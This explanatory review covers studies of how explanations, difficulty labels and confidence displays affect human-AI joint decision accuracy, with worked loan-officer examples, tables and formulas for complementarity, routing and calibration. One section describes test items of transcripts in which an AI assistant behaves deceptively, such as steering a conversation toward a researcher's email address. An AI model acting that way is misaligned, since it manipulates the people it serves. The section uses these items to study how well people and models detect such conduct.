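# Explanations, difficulty indicators and uncertainty displays in AI-assisted decisions: what the studies found

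## The decision, the three aids and the measure of success

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision, either accepting the proposal or overriding it. For example, a doctor may see a prediction of whether a patient will return to hospital, or a judge may see an estimate of reoffending before ruling on bail. Organisations keep a person in the process partly because law and ethics demand that someone answer for the decision, and partly in the hope that the person will catch the AI's mistakes. But people often cannot judge whether a recommendation is correct, so they follow wrong advice or override right advice, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues observed in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023).

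Designers have tried to help users by accompanying the AI's answer with an explanation, a mark that the case is hard (a difficulty indicator), or a display of how uncertain the AI is. Each of these aids takes up some of the user's attention and may make decisions better or worse. Researchers study an aid's effects with a type of experiment that has become fairly standard.

### The standard experiment

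The participant works through a series of cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. For each case, the participant reads the material, sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision, which the researchers score. Most decisions have two options, such as lend or refuse, hire or reject, or release or detain.

Experiments differ in when the AI's advice appears. Some show it from the start. Others ask participants to give their own answer first, then show the AI's answer and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice. Twenty asked for an answer first and four showed the advice from the start, with some studies using both designs.

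A participant who ends with the AI's correct answer may have recognised good advice or may have thought the same all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that researchers can tell these apart only if they record the participant's own answer before showing the advice. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent judgement before the advice arrives. People who have already committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it. Results from experiments that ask for an answer first may therefore not apply to a bank whose software displays the advice immediately.

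Two more features of these experiments affect how widely their results apply. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and the average study had about 309 participants. About seven studies used a simulated AI, in which the researchers created the advice themselves instead of running a model. Simulation lets researchers set exactly how often the advice is wrong, but people may behave differently with a working system, whose errors aren't planned.

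### One loan application with each aid

Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application for a 12,000-euro loan. The file lists the applicant's income, existing debts, years in the present job and payment history. The AI's answer is "refuse". If the screen shows only that word, the officer is getting prediction-only advice, which is the AI's answer without an explanation or any indication of confidence or difficulty.

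One of the three aids is an explanation of the AI's suggestion. A common type is the feature attribution, which shows which parts of the input pushed the AI towards its answer. On the loan screen, a row of bars might show that two missed payments and a high level of debt push towards refusal, while eight years in the same job push towards approval. For text, designers usually highlight words. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had crowd workers judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, and for some of them coloured the words that had weighed most in the AI's prediction. They describe the hope that such displays will teach users when to trust a suggestion and when to be sceptical, for instance because the explanation makes no sense. A loan officer who knows that a bank's error caused the two missed payments has a reason to override the refusal,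 but without the bars might never have connected the error with the refusal.

A difficulty indicator would put a label such as "difficult case" next to the application to direct the officer's effort to the cases that need it. How the officer should respond depends on whether such cases are hard for loan officers, for the AI or for both. If loan officers tend to misjudge them and the AI does well, the label is a reason to rely on the advice. If the AI does badly too, it is a reason to ask for more documents or a colleague's opinion. Several earlier experiments cited in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of two decision-support interfaces for industrial tasks, associate harder tasks with more overreliance. This is a reason to want help with difficult cases, but it does not establish that a label would reduce overreliance.

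An uncertainty display adds a confidence level to the AI's answer, for example "refuse, 62% confident". The officer can then give a 95% answer more weight than a 55% one, which in a yes/no decision is little better than a coin toss. The number helps only if it matches, on average, how often the AI is right (calibration) and tends to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong (discrimination). It doesn't show whether the missed payments or the debts were decisive, as the bars do, though the bars may look just as persuasive when the answer is wrong.

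### Joint accuracy, reliance and complementarity

The plainest measure of success is joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with AI advice. Several other terms describe how the person arrived at those decisions:

- **Overreliance** is following AI advice that is wrong. The officer turns down a sound borrower because the AI's answer was "refuse".
- **Underreliance** is rejecting AI advice that is right in favour of a wrong answer of one's own. The officer lends to someone who will default, against a correct "refuse".
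- **Appropriate reliance** is following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Researchers differ on how to count cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. If the officer had already wrongly decided to refuse, and the AI also advised refusing, the final decision follows wrong advice. A common method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts this as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because the AI only confirmed what the person already thought, and nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Both methods are in use, so overreliance rates from different experiments may not be comparable.

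Complementarity is joint accuracy higher than that of the person alone and of the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, put this formally. If L is the average error on a set of cases, the person and the AI achieve complementarity when

L(together) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }.

The condition is a rather blunt test because it is either met or not. A gain of one case in a thousand counts as much as a gain of a hundred. A weak person and a weak AI can meet it and still decide badly, and it leaves out the extra time people spend on the advice. No one can check the condition while a decision is under way, because that requires the correct answers. Schoeffer and colleagues use a looser definition that compares the joint result only with the AI's. The two definitions are equivalent when the AI is at least as accurate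 as the person.

A full test of an aid therefore needs four figures: the accuracy of the person alone, of the AI alone, of the person with prediction-only advice, and of the person with the advice plus the aid. Leaving one out can make a poor arrangement look good. Bansal and colleagues collected results from earlier studies of explained advice, including an experiment in which crowd workers tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. People were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's answers and explanations. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so using it without people would have been more accurate. These three figures also don't show how much the explanations contributed, because answers alone from so accurate an AI might have raised the score by as much. Only the comparison between prediction-only advice and advice plus the aid isolates the aid's effect. In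 their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues included the AI's confidence in the baseline, so those results measure what explanations add to predictions shown with a confidence figure, rather than to predictions alone.

### A hundred cases

In an invented example, a loan officer and an AI each judge the same 100 applications. Both are right in 60, only the AI is right in 20, only the officer is right in 10, and neither is right in the last 10. Alone, the officer's accuracy is 70% (60 + 10) and the AI's is 80% (60 + 20). The accuracy ceiling, the share of cases in which at least one of them is right, is 90% (60 + 20 + 10).

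When the officer decides with the AI's advice, the 60 cases both get right stay right. It is reasonable to assume that the 10 both get wrong stay wrong, since in a yes/no decision both have given the same wrong answer and nothing prompts the officer to doubt it. Joint accuracy therefore depends on the 30 cases in which they disagree. The AI is right in 20 of these and the officer in 10, so joint accuracy is 60, plus the number of those 20 in which the officer adopts the AI's answer, plus the number of those 10 in which the officer rejects it.

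| Who decides | Correct among the 20 only the AI has right | Correct among the 10 only the officer has right | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| AI alone | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Officer with prediction-only advice | 15 | 6 | 81 |
| Officer with an aid that raises acceptance to 90% | 18 | 1 | 79 |
| Officer with an aid that helps tell right advice from wrong | 17 | 7 | 84 |
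| Accuracy ceiling | 20 | 10 | 90 |

With prediction-only advice the officer scores 81, one more than the AI, so the pair just achieves complementarity. Suppose the bank then adds an explanation that officers find convincing whether or not the answer is right, and acceptance rises to 90% for both good and bad answers. The officer now accepts 18 of the 20 good answers, a gain of three, but rejects only 1 of the 10 bad ones, a loss of five. The score falls to 79. A test that compared this officer only with an unaided one would still show a gain of nine points.

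The aid that yields 17 and 7 brings the score to 84. It changes which answers the officer adopts but barely changes how often the officer sides with the AI, which happens in 20 of the 30 disagreements, compared with 19 under prediction-only advice.

An aid that works only by raising or lowering acceptance cannot lift the officer's expected score above the AI's own score of 80. If the officer adopts the same share p of good and bad answers, the expected score is 60 + 20p + 10(1 − p), or 70 + 10p, which reaches 80 only when p is 1. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, in yes/no decisions where the AI does better than chance, a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong never beats the AI on average. They also show that the same acceptance rate can lead to very different accuracy. If the AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a user follows it in exactly 7, the user may get anything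 from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven.

The officer who scores 79 can be described as relying on the AI both too much and too little. In the 30 disagreements, this officer accepted nine wrong answers from the AI and rejected two right ones, which looks like overreliance. But accepting the AI's answer in all 30 would have scored 80, so an officer who couldn't get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones should have followed it more often, and by that standard relied on it too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace such contradictions to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, and measure separately how often people follow the AI and how well they choose when to follow it.

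For a person and an AI to be more accurate together than the better of them is alone, an aid must therefore help the person tell right advice from wrong. This is possible only if the person can detect some sign of the AI's errors. If the errors are random, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average. Getting people to accept more advice can still help where they reject good advice too often, but at best it makes them as accurate as the AI alone.

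### Origins

The concern that people rely too much or too little on machines is older than AI advice. It comes from research on automation aids such as cockpit and alarm displays, where an operator must decide whether to act on a signal that may be false. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the measurement of reliance to studies such as Lee and Moray's in the early 1990s and Lee and See's in 2004, and dates the surge of AI-advice experiments to around 2020. Those experiments borrowed their design from psychological research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. Interest in explanations grew alongside them, as neural networks became more accurate and harder to understand. In *Explain to Decide*, Rogha (2023) describes a growing literature on explainable AI, which tries to make the workings and outputs of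 such models understandable to people, but found that fewer researchers had examined how explanations affect the joint performance of people and AI.

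## Estimating how much an aid could add

A bank considering adding an explanation or a confidence figure to its loan software can first estimate how much accuracy it could gain. It takes past applications with known outcomes, has loan officers judge them without advice, and runs the AI on the same applications. The share of cases that the officer, the AI or both get right is the accuracy ceiling. Both must judge the same cases because the bank can't tell from two separate accuracy figures how far their errors overlap.

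### Similar accuracy, different errors

Suppose the officer and the AI each get 80 of 100 applications right. If they fail on the same 20, the ceiling is 80% and no aid that helps the officer choose between the two answers can add anything. If they never fail on the same application, the ceiling is 100%. If their errors are independent, they fail together in about 4 cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 100) and the ceiling is 96%. In general,

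ceiling = accuracy of the better party + share of cases that only the weaker party gets right.

The last term is the most that choosing well between the two answers could add to the better party's score. In the earlier example of 100 applications, it was the 10 that only the officer got right. If an upgrade raised the AI's score from 80 to 85 but left only 3 such applications, the ceiling on their combined score would fall from 90 to 88.

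Lucky guesses inflate the ceiling, because someone who tosses a coin in a yes/no decision will be right on about half of the AI's errors. In the experiment with deceptive hotel reviews, crowd workers alone did little better than a coin toss and the AI was right 87% of the time. The ceiling would be almost 94% if the workers' errors were independent of the AI's. Most of the extra seven points would come from guesswork, and no interface could help people recognise which guesses to keep. It is therefore worth having several people judge each case and checking whether most of them are right when the AI is wrong.

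### How close people have come to the ceiling

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), although people did better with the AI than without it.

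When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by about 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about 0.54. Combinations showed losses on tasks that called for a decision and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that results did not differ significantly by whether the AI's advice included an explanation, or by whether it included a confidence figure. The experiments they compared also differed in task, participants and AI, so the finding doesn't show how much either aid would add to prediction-only advice within one experiment. But it gives designers little reason to expect that adding either aid alone will turn a performance loss into a gain.

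Averages of this kind leave out the ceiling, but readers can calculate it from the counts that Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give for seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* In all seven, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. Five used a simulated AI. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, with ceilings calculated from the counts.

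| Task | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Joint accuracy | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | Simulated | 76 | 80 | 77 | 95 |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | Simulated | 59 | 70 | 66 | 80 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | Real | 79 | 78 | 88 | 95 |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | Simulated | 73 | 83 | 78 | 93 |
| Inflammation in capsule endoscopy | Simulated | 78 | 81 | 80 | 90 |
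| Ulcerative colitis activity | Simulated | 83 | 80 | 84 | 95 |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77 | 73 | 80 | 87 |

For knee lesions, the ceiling was 15 points above the AI's accuracy, but the radiologists who saw the AI's advice were 3 points less accurate than the AI. Three studies, of spinal fractures, colitis and colorectal lesions, found complementarity. In all three, the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, which matches the pattern in the meta-analysis.

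The ceiling can be exceeded. In the colorectal study, clinician and AI were both wrong at first in 1,371 decisions, and the clinician's final answer was right in 245 of them. A second look at the case can produce an answer that neither had at first. An explanation might do the same if it adds information to the AI's answer.

### Conditions for complementarity

Joint accuracy can differ from the AI's accuracy only because of cases where the final answer differs from the AI's. The analysis here assumes that the person never abandons an answer they share with the AI. The person with advice then beats the AI alone if their overrides of the AI are right more often than wrong, and beats the unaided person if switches to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong. Campagner and colleagues call these conditions human correction and algorithmic correction. They prove that, under the assumption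 about shared answers, complementarity, in which the person with advice beats both the AI alone and the unaided person, occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is more accurate than the unaided person, complementarity depends only on human correction.

In the example of 100 applications, the loan officer who saw only the AI's prediction met both conditions, making 6 right overrides and 5 wrong ones, and 15 right switches and 4 wrong ones. With the persuasive explanation, the officer made 1 right override and 2 wrong ones, and so did not meet the condition for human correction.

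People sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI, and the general version of the conditions allows for this. Right overrides must outnumber wrong ones by more than the net loss from abandoning shared answers, and the same holds for switches. The orthopaedists who read spinal X-rays abandoned 16 shared answers that were right and 10 that were wrong, a net loss of 6. They also made 45 right overrides and 9 wrong ones, a surplus of 36, so they beat the AI by 30 decisions out of 288.

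The formal model covers decisions with two possible answers. Its basic setting also assumes that the person's and the AI's judgments are independent given the true state of the case, and that each does better than chance on both positive and negative cases. The correction conditions only tally outcomes, so they hold even when errors are correlated. To check them, researchers must record both the person's own answer before the advice appears and the final decision. Researchers can therefore use the conditions to explain why an arrangement worked or failed in a trial, but not to forecast the result beforehand.

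They can also show what kind of help people needed. In Campagner and colleagues' counts for knee lesions, most of the lost accuracy came from underreliance. When only the AI had been right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of 284 decisions. When only the radiologist had been right, the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of 223. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but an aid that made these radiologists more doubtful of the AI would have addressed the smaller source of error.

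### Why routing by confidence gained almost nothing

If a person adds value only in certain cases, an organisation might send just those cases to a person and let the AI decide the rest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and 420 online participants. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, questions about long texts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving deceptively. For each item, they collected 20 answers from the AI and three to five from people, then took the most common AI answer and the most common human answer. They dropped one set of factual questions, on which the AI was almost perfect. They used 40% of the remaining items to tune the routing and tested it on the other 952.

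The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items. The participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%, and individual participants were right on 43.5%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even always choosing correctly between the AI's answer and people's answer would give an accuracy of about 78%.

The routing rules kept the AI's answer unless its confidence was low and, under some rules, the participants' confidence was also high. The best rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four items in 952. A study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

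Xu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the 19-point gap in accuracy and partly to overlapping errors. Low confidence can show that the AI is likely to be wrong, but handing the item to a person helps only if the person is more likely to be right. Of the 122 test items with the lowest AI confidence, the AI got 37.7% right and the participants' majority answer was right on 35.2%, so handing all of these items to people would have lowered accuracy. Choosing whichever was right on each item would have raised accuracy to 53.3%, but the confidence figures didn't identify which one that was.

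On the three sets of deception transcripts, confidence did not even help to find the AI's errors. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means confidence carries no information. Every method tested scored about 0.5 on these transcripts, while the best method reached about 0.8 on the low-confidence items from all the sets. Calibration can't improve the score on the deception transcripts, because it changes the confidence figures without separating right answers from wrong ones.

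Yet people and AI also differed most usefully on two of the deception sets. In one, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. Routing items by type of threat might therefore work better than routing them by confidence. This is only a suggestion based on reading the items, and the participants were lay people facing a single model.

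### Showing the AI's two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to make people more accurate on the low-confidence items. A separate group of 46 participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

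Most of the improvement came from participants adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 items the AI had right and by 5.3 points on the 76 it had wrong, though the researchers could not distinguish the smaller rise from chance. After weighting by the number of items, about two thirds of the total gain came from the items the AI had right. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

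The display was most useful when it made an answer quicker to check, for example by giving readers of a long story something specific to look for. On tedious problems, people could accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the reasoning that a careful person might have completed alone. No group saw only the AI's single answer, so the experiment can't establish whether adding a second answer and explanations worked better than showing that answer alone.

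### Combining independent judgements as a benchmark

An aid that beats prediction-only advice may still be a poor choice if a simple procedure without an aid is more accurate. One such procedure is the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

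Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets from medical diagnosis, misinformation detection, review classification and rearrest prediction. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Instead of running the procedure with new participants, the researchers paired unaided judgements that people had already made on the same case and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree's decisions were more accurate than those of people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data.

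The tree's advantage came from how the two methods settle disagreements. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, people shown its advice adopted it 34% of the time, whereas the independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person sided against the AI 47% of the time, while people shown the advice rejected it 80% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

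Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 displays that offered explanations or other information about the AI. The tree was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as 2 and less accurate than 3. Three of the 11 were weak competitors because they gave an explanation without the AI's answer. All 3 displays that were more accurate than the tree came from the hotel-review task, where an unaided second person was hardly more accurate than chance.

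The tree therefore depends on people who are reasonably good at the task. With p for the accuracy of each person and q for that of the AI, and with independent errors, its accuracy is

pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp.

The three terms are the chance that the first person and the AI are both right, the chance that both people are right and the AI is wrong, and the chance that the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. For loan officers who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the terms add up to 82.6%.

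The formula also shows when the AI would do better alone. The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so the tree is more accurate than the AI when p²(1 − q) is greater than (1 − p)²q. If each person is right 70% of the time, the tree does better than an AI with accuracy below about 84%. If each person is right 60% of the time, the AI's accuracy must be below about 69%. Correlated errors would change these figures.

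The procedure takes more work than an ordinary aid, which needs only one person per case. A second person was needed in between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The procedure is of little use when a decision cannot wait or no second qualified person is available. It also requires decisions with only two options, because with more options all three judges could disagree. Where it is feasible, an organisation can calculate the procedure's likely accuracy from the unaided judgements it already collected for the ceiling.

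### The curve V(x)

Some organisations can't add a second person, and many want to know at which levels of AI confidence a person helps. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measures this with a curve, V(x). It gives the chance that a person answers a yes/no question correctly after seeing x, the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is "yes".

At each AI probability x, people's accuracy is compared with the accuracy of simply following the AI. Answering "yes" at x = 0.9 is right 90% of the time, and answering "no" at x = 0.2 is right 80% of the time, so following the AI is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. Suppose loan officers decide correctly in 84% of cases when they see a 90% probability of default, and in 68% of cases when they see 55%. They do six percentage points worse than they would by following the AI in the first situation, and thirteen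 points better in the second. Someone who combined the AI's probability perfectly with their own knowledge would do at least as well as following the AI at every x.

An organisation that knows the curve and how often the AI gives each probability can estimate the accuracy of several arrangements without testing each one. If people decide every case and see every probability, expected accuracy is the average of V(x) over the cases. If the AI may decide some cases alone, the organisation can take the larger of V(x) and max{x, 1 − x} at each point. If the curve is convex (bends upwards throughout), showing people the exact probability is at least as good as blurring or withholding it. If it isn't, hiding some of the detail may improve decisions, for instance because people put in less effort when they see a precise figure.

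Agarwal and colleagues tried the method on fact-checking. Online participants saw the AI's probability that a statement was true, could search the web for evidence, and then judged whether it was true. From these judgements, the researchers estimated the curve and predicted the accuracy of five arrangements, which they then tested on new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

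Participants did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. It worked best to let the AI decide those cases and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's probability. People added accuracy in the uncertain cases through their own judgement, and withholding the probability there made no detectable difference. But when people had to decide every case, showing them the probability significantly improved accuracy.

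The method relies on the strong assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability x, not on how the interface expresses it or which AI assessments produced it. For example, a message shown only for 70% cases must have the same effect as one shown for an even mix of 50% and 90% cases. When the person and the AI draw on the same evidence, this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. The fact-checking data departed from it in a few respects, but the predictions were still accurate.

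Using the curve also requires a calibrated AI and enough decisions with known answers across the full range of probabilities. The curve doesn't cover systems that collect the person's own answer first and then combine it with the AI's. A curve measured with only the AI's probability shown can't predict the effect of an explanation, because an explanation changes what people see at the same probability. A designer would have to measure a second curve with the explanation shown and compare the two.

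## Showing how confident the AI is

Even a calibrated confidence figure, which the curve V(x) requires, may give the person reading it no help with the case at hand.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a confidence figure matches the share of right answers among the cases given that figure. Discrimination depends only on how well the figures rank right answers above wrong ones. A discrimination score of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the figures give no information about which answers are right. A tie between a right answer and a wrong one counts as half a correct ranking.

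Suppose three versions of a loan AI give the same answers on 100 applications, and 80 of the answers are right. The versions differ only in the confidence they display.

| Version | Confidence displayed | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Graded | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Inflated | 99% on the same 60, 90% on the same 40 | 15.4 points | 0.78 |

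If the AI shows the same confidence for every answer, the loan officer knows that about 20 of the answers are wrong but not which ones. The figure is perfectly calibrated, but showing it with every answer gives the officer no more information than printing it once in the manual.

The graded version is right on 57 of the 60 applications marked 95% and on 23 of the 40 marked 57.5%. An officer can follow it on the 60 and decide the other 40 alone. If officers get 70% of those 40 right, the total is 57 + 28 = 85 correct decisions, five more than the AI gets alone. If they get 50% right, the total is 57 + 20 = 77, three fewer than the AI gets alone. They break even at 57.5%, the AI's own accuracy on these applications. So the benefit depends on how accurate people are when the AI's confidence is low, and they may be much less accurate on those cases than on average.

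The inflated version has the same discrimination as the graded one because it ranks the applications in the same order. But an officer who trusts the 90% figure has little reason to recheck the 40 weak answers, and an officer who follows every answer scores 80. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size, which gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 32.5 = 15.4 points.

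Developers can usually repair calibration after training, with a function that adjusts the model's confidence figures. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, did this for a neural network that forecast rain. The calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 0.8, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. Discrimination is harder to improve. Improving it typically requires changing the model or its training, according to Li and Steyvers (2025) in *Beyond Accuracy*.

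Li and Steyvers also worked out how much discrimination is worth. In the simplest version of their model, the user is right with probability c on every case and takes the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies a better chance than c. The AI is right with probability θ. On a log-odds scale, its confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, with the two centres d standard deviations apart. The user's expected accuracy is then

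c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], with r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The first term covers the cases the user decides alone, and the second covers the right answers the user takes from the AI.

A user who is right 70% of the time has an expected accuracy of about 83% with an AI that has 75% accuracy and discrimination of 0.85, but about 80% with an AI that has 80% accuracy and discrimination of 0.60. The less accurate AI helps this user more, but it couldn't help a user who is only guessing more, because that user should always follow the AI. Li and Steyvers report that an experiment supported the model. Its 110 online participants judged which colour was most common among moving dots, and they made better decisions when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

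The model assumes that the user is just as accurate when the AI is unsure as when it is sure. But in many tasks, the same cases are hard for both the user and the AI.

### When people and the AI struggle with the same cases

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI about 75%. Only some participants saw the AI's confidence.

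Participants who saw the AI's confidence were better at judging when to trust it. They followed the AI more when its confidence was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%. Yet their joint accuracy with the AI was no higher. Zhang and colleagues explain that people and the AI tended to make errors on the same cases, so participants who doubted the AI on a hard case had no better answer of their own. They were in much the same position as the loan officers who get only half of the doubtful applications right. Xu and colleagues later had the same problem when they handed low-confidence items to people.

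The result doesn't rule out a gain in other tasks. In the census task, people had little information beyond the details on the screen. A loan officer who can phone the applicant can get information that the AI lacks, and can use a low confidence figure to decide when to call.

### Confidence from weak and strong AIs

The AI in the census task was more accurate than its users, but Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, varied the AI's accuracy as well as the display. They had 135 crowd workers sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each participant worked with a neural network that was less accurate than people, about as accurate or more accurate. Participants classified a photograph, saw the network's advice, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. About half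 saw only the network's top category. The others saw all the categories it rated likely, with darker green showing higher confidence.

The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate network and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate. It made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the most accurate network and about 64% with the least accurate.

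The display also changed how often people revised their first answer. It raised the odds of switching by 56% among users of the weakest network and lowered them by 30% among users of the strongest. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that participants with the strongest network kept answers they were sure of when the network showed low confidence. The weakest network had the largest calibration error, so its confidence figures may have misled people. The researchers could not separate the effects of accuracy and calibration, because the two varied together.

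The confidence display also showed the network's second and third choices, so the difference may not be due to confidence alone. Each combination of network and display had only 20 to 24 participants, and the analysis adjusted for the noise in the photographs but not for differences in ability between people. A few unusually good participants in one group could have produced a difference as small as 14% in the odds.

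### Holding accuracy fixed and changing the confidence

To measure the effect of inaccurate confidence ratings, researchers have to vary the ratings without changing the AI's accuracy. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered a puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had been right on about 26%.

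Fregosi and colleagues called an item calibrated if correct advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice was labelled low confidence. Eight items were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, with the labels reversed, and five had a medium label. Accuracy rose between the first and final answers by 20 percentage points on the calibrated items (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

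Participants evidently relied on the confidence labels. When their initial answer was wrong and the AI was right, the ratio of rejections of the advice to acceptances was about 0.5 under high confidence and about 6 under low confidence. When their initial answer was right and the AI was wrong, the ratio of participants who followed the AI to those who kept their own answer was 0.46 under high confidence and 0.14 under low confidence.

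Calibrating a real AI should not be expected to add 18 points. Calibration usually describes a set of answers, not a single answer. As a set, the eight calibrated items represent an AI that is always more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and the other seven represent the reverse. The difference between 20 and 2 therefore compares the best and worst that confidence can do at separating right answers from wrong ones, and recalibrating a working system makes a much smaller change.

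The 18 points are uncertain even as a measure of that distance. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and label on each, so the effect of the labels can't be separated from that of the puzzles. The calibrated puzzles may simply have been ones where a hint helped more. The share of right advice matters too, since only right advice can correct a wrong first answer. The confidence intervals look narrow because 184 people gave thousands of answers, but those answers concern only 15 puzzles.

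The study also had no condition without confidence labels, so although it shows that people act on the labels, it doesn't show whether they make better decisions with them than with the AI's answers alone. Almost as many labels misled as helped on these 20 puzzles, so the answers alone might have led to equally good decisions.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to testing calibration itself. They randomly assigned 126 people to three groups and asked them to identify which of three cities a photograph showed. They held the AI's accuracy at 70% in every group but set its average confidence at 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

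| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy over the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People followed more wrong advice when the AI's stated confidence was too high and rejected more correct advice when it was too low. An error of 10 points in either direction lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised it as such. This experiment also had no group without confidence figures, so it supports calibrating figures that users will see, but it isn't evidence for adding them.

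### Alignment with the person's own confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure can lead to bad decisions when people combine it with their own beliefs. Suppose an AI gives each of a large batch of loan applicants a 60% chance of default, and 60% of them do default. If loan officers worry more about the applicants who will repay than about those who will default, combining the AI's figure with their own judgment will lead them to rate the repayers as riskier.

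In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) consider how confident the AI and the person each are that an event will happen. They call the two confidence values aligned if the event never becomes less likely when one or both values rise and neither falls. To measure misalignment, they compare pairs of values, each with one from the AI and one from the person. They look for the largest drop in how often the event actually happens between one pair and another in which neither value is lower.

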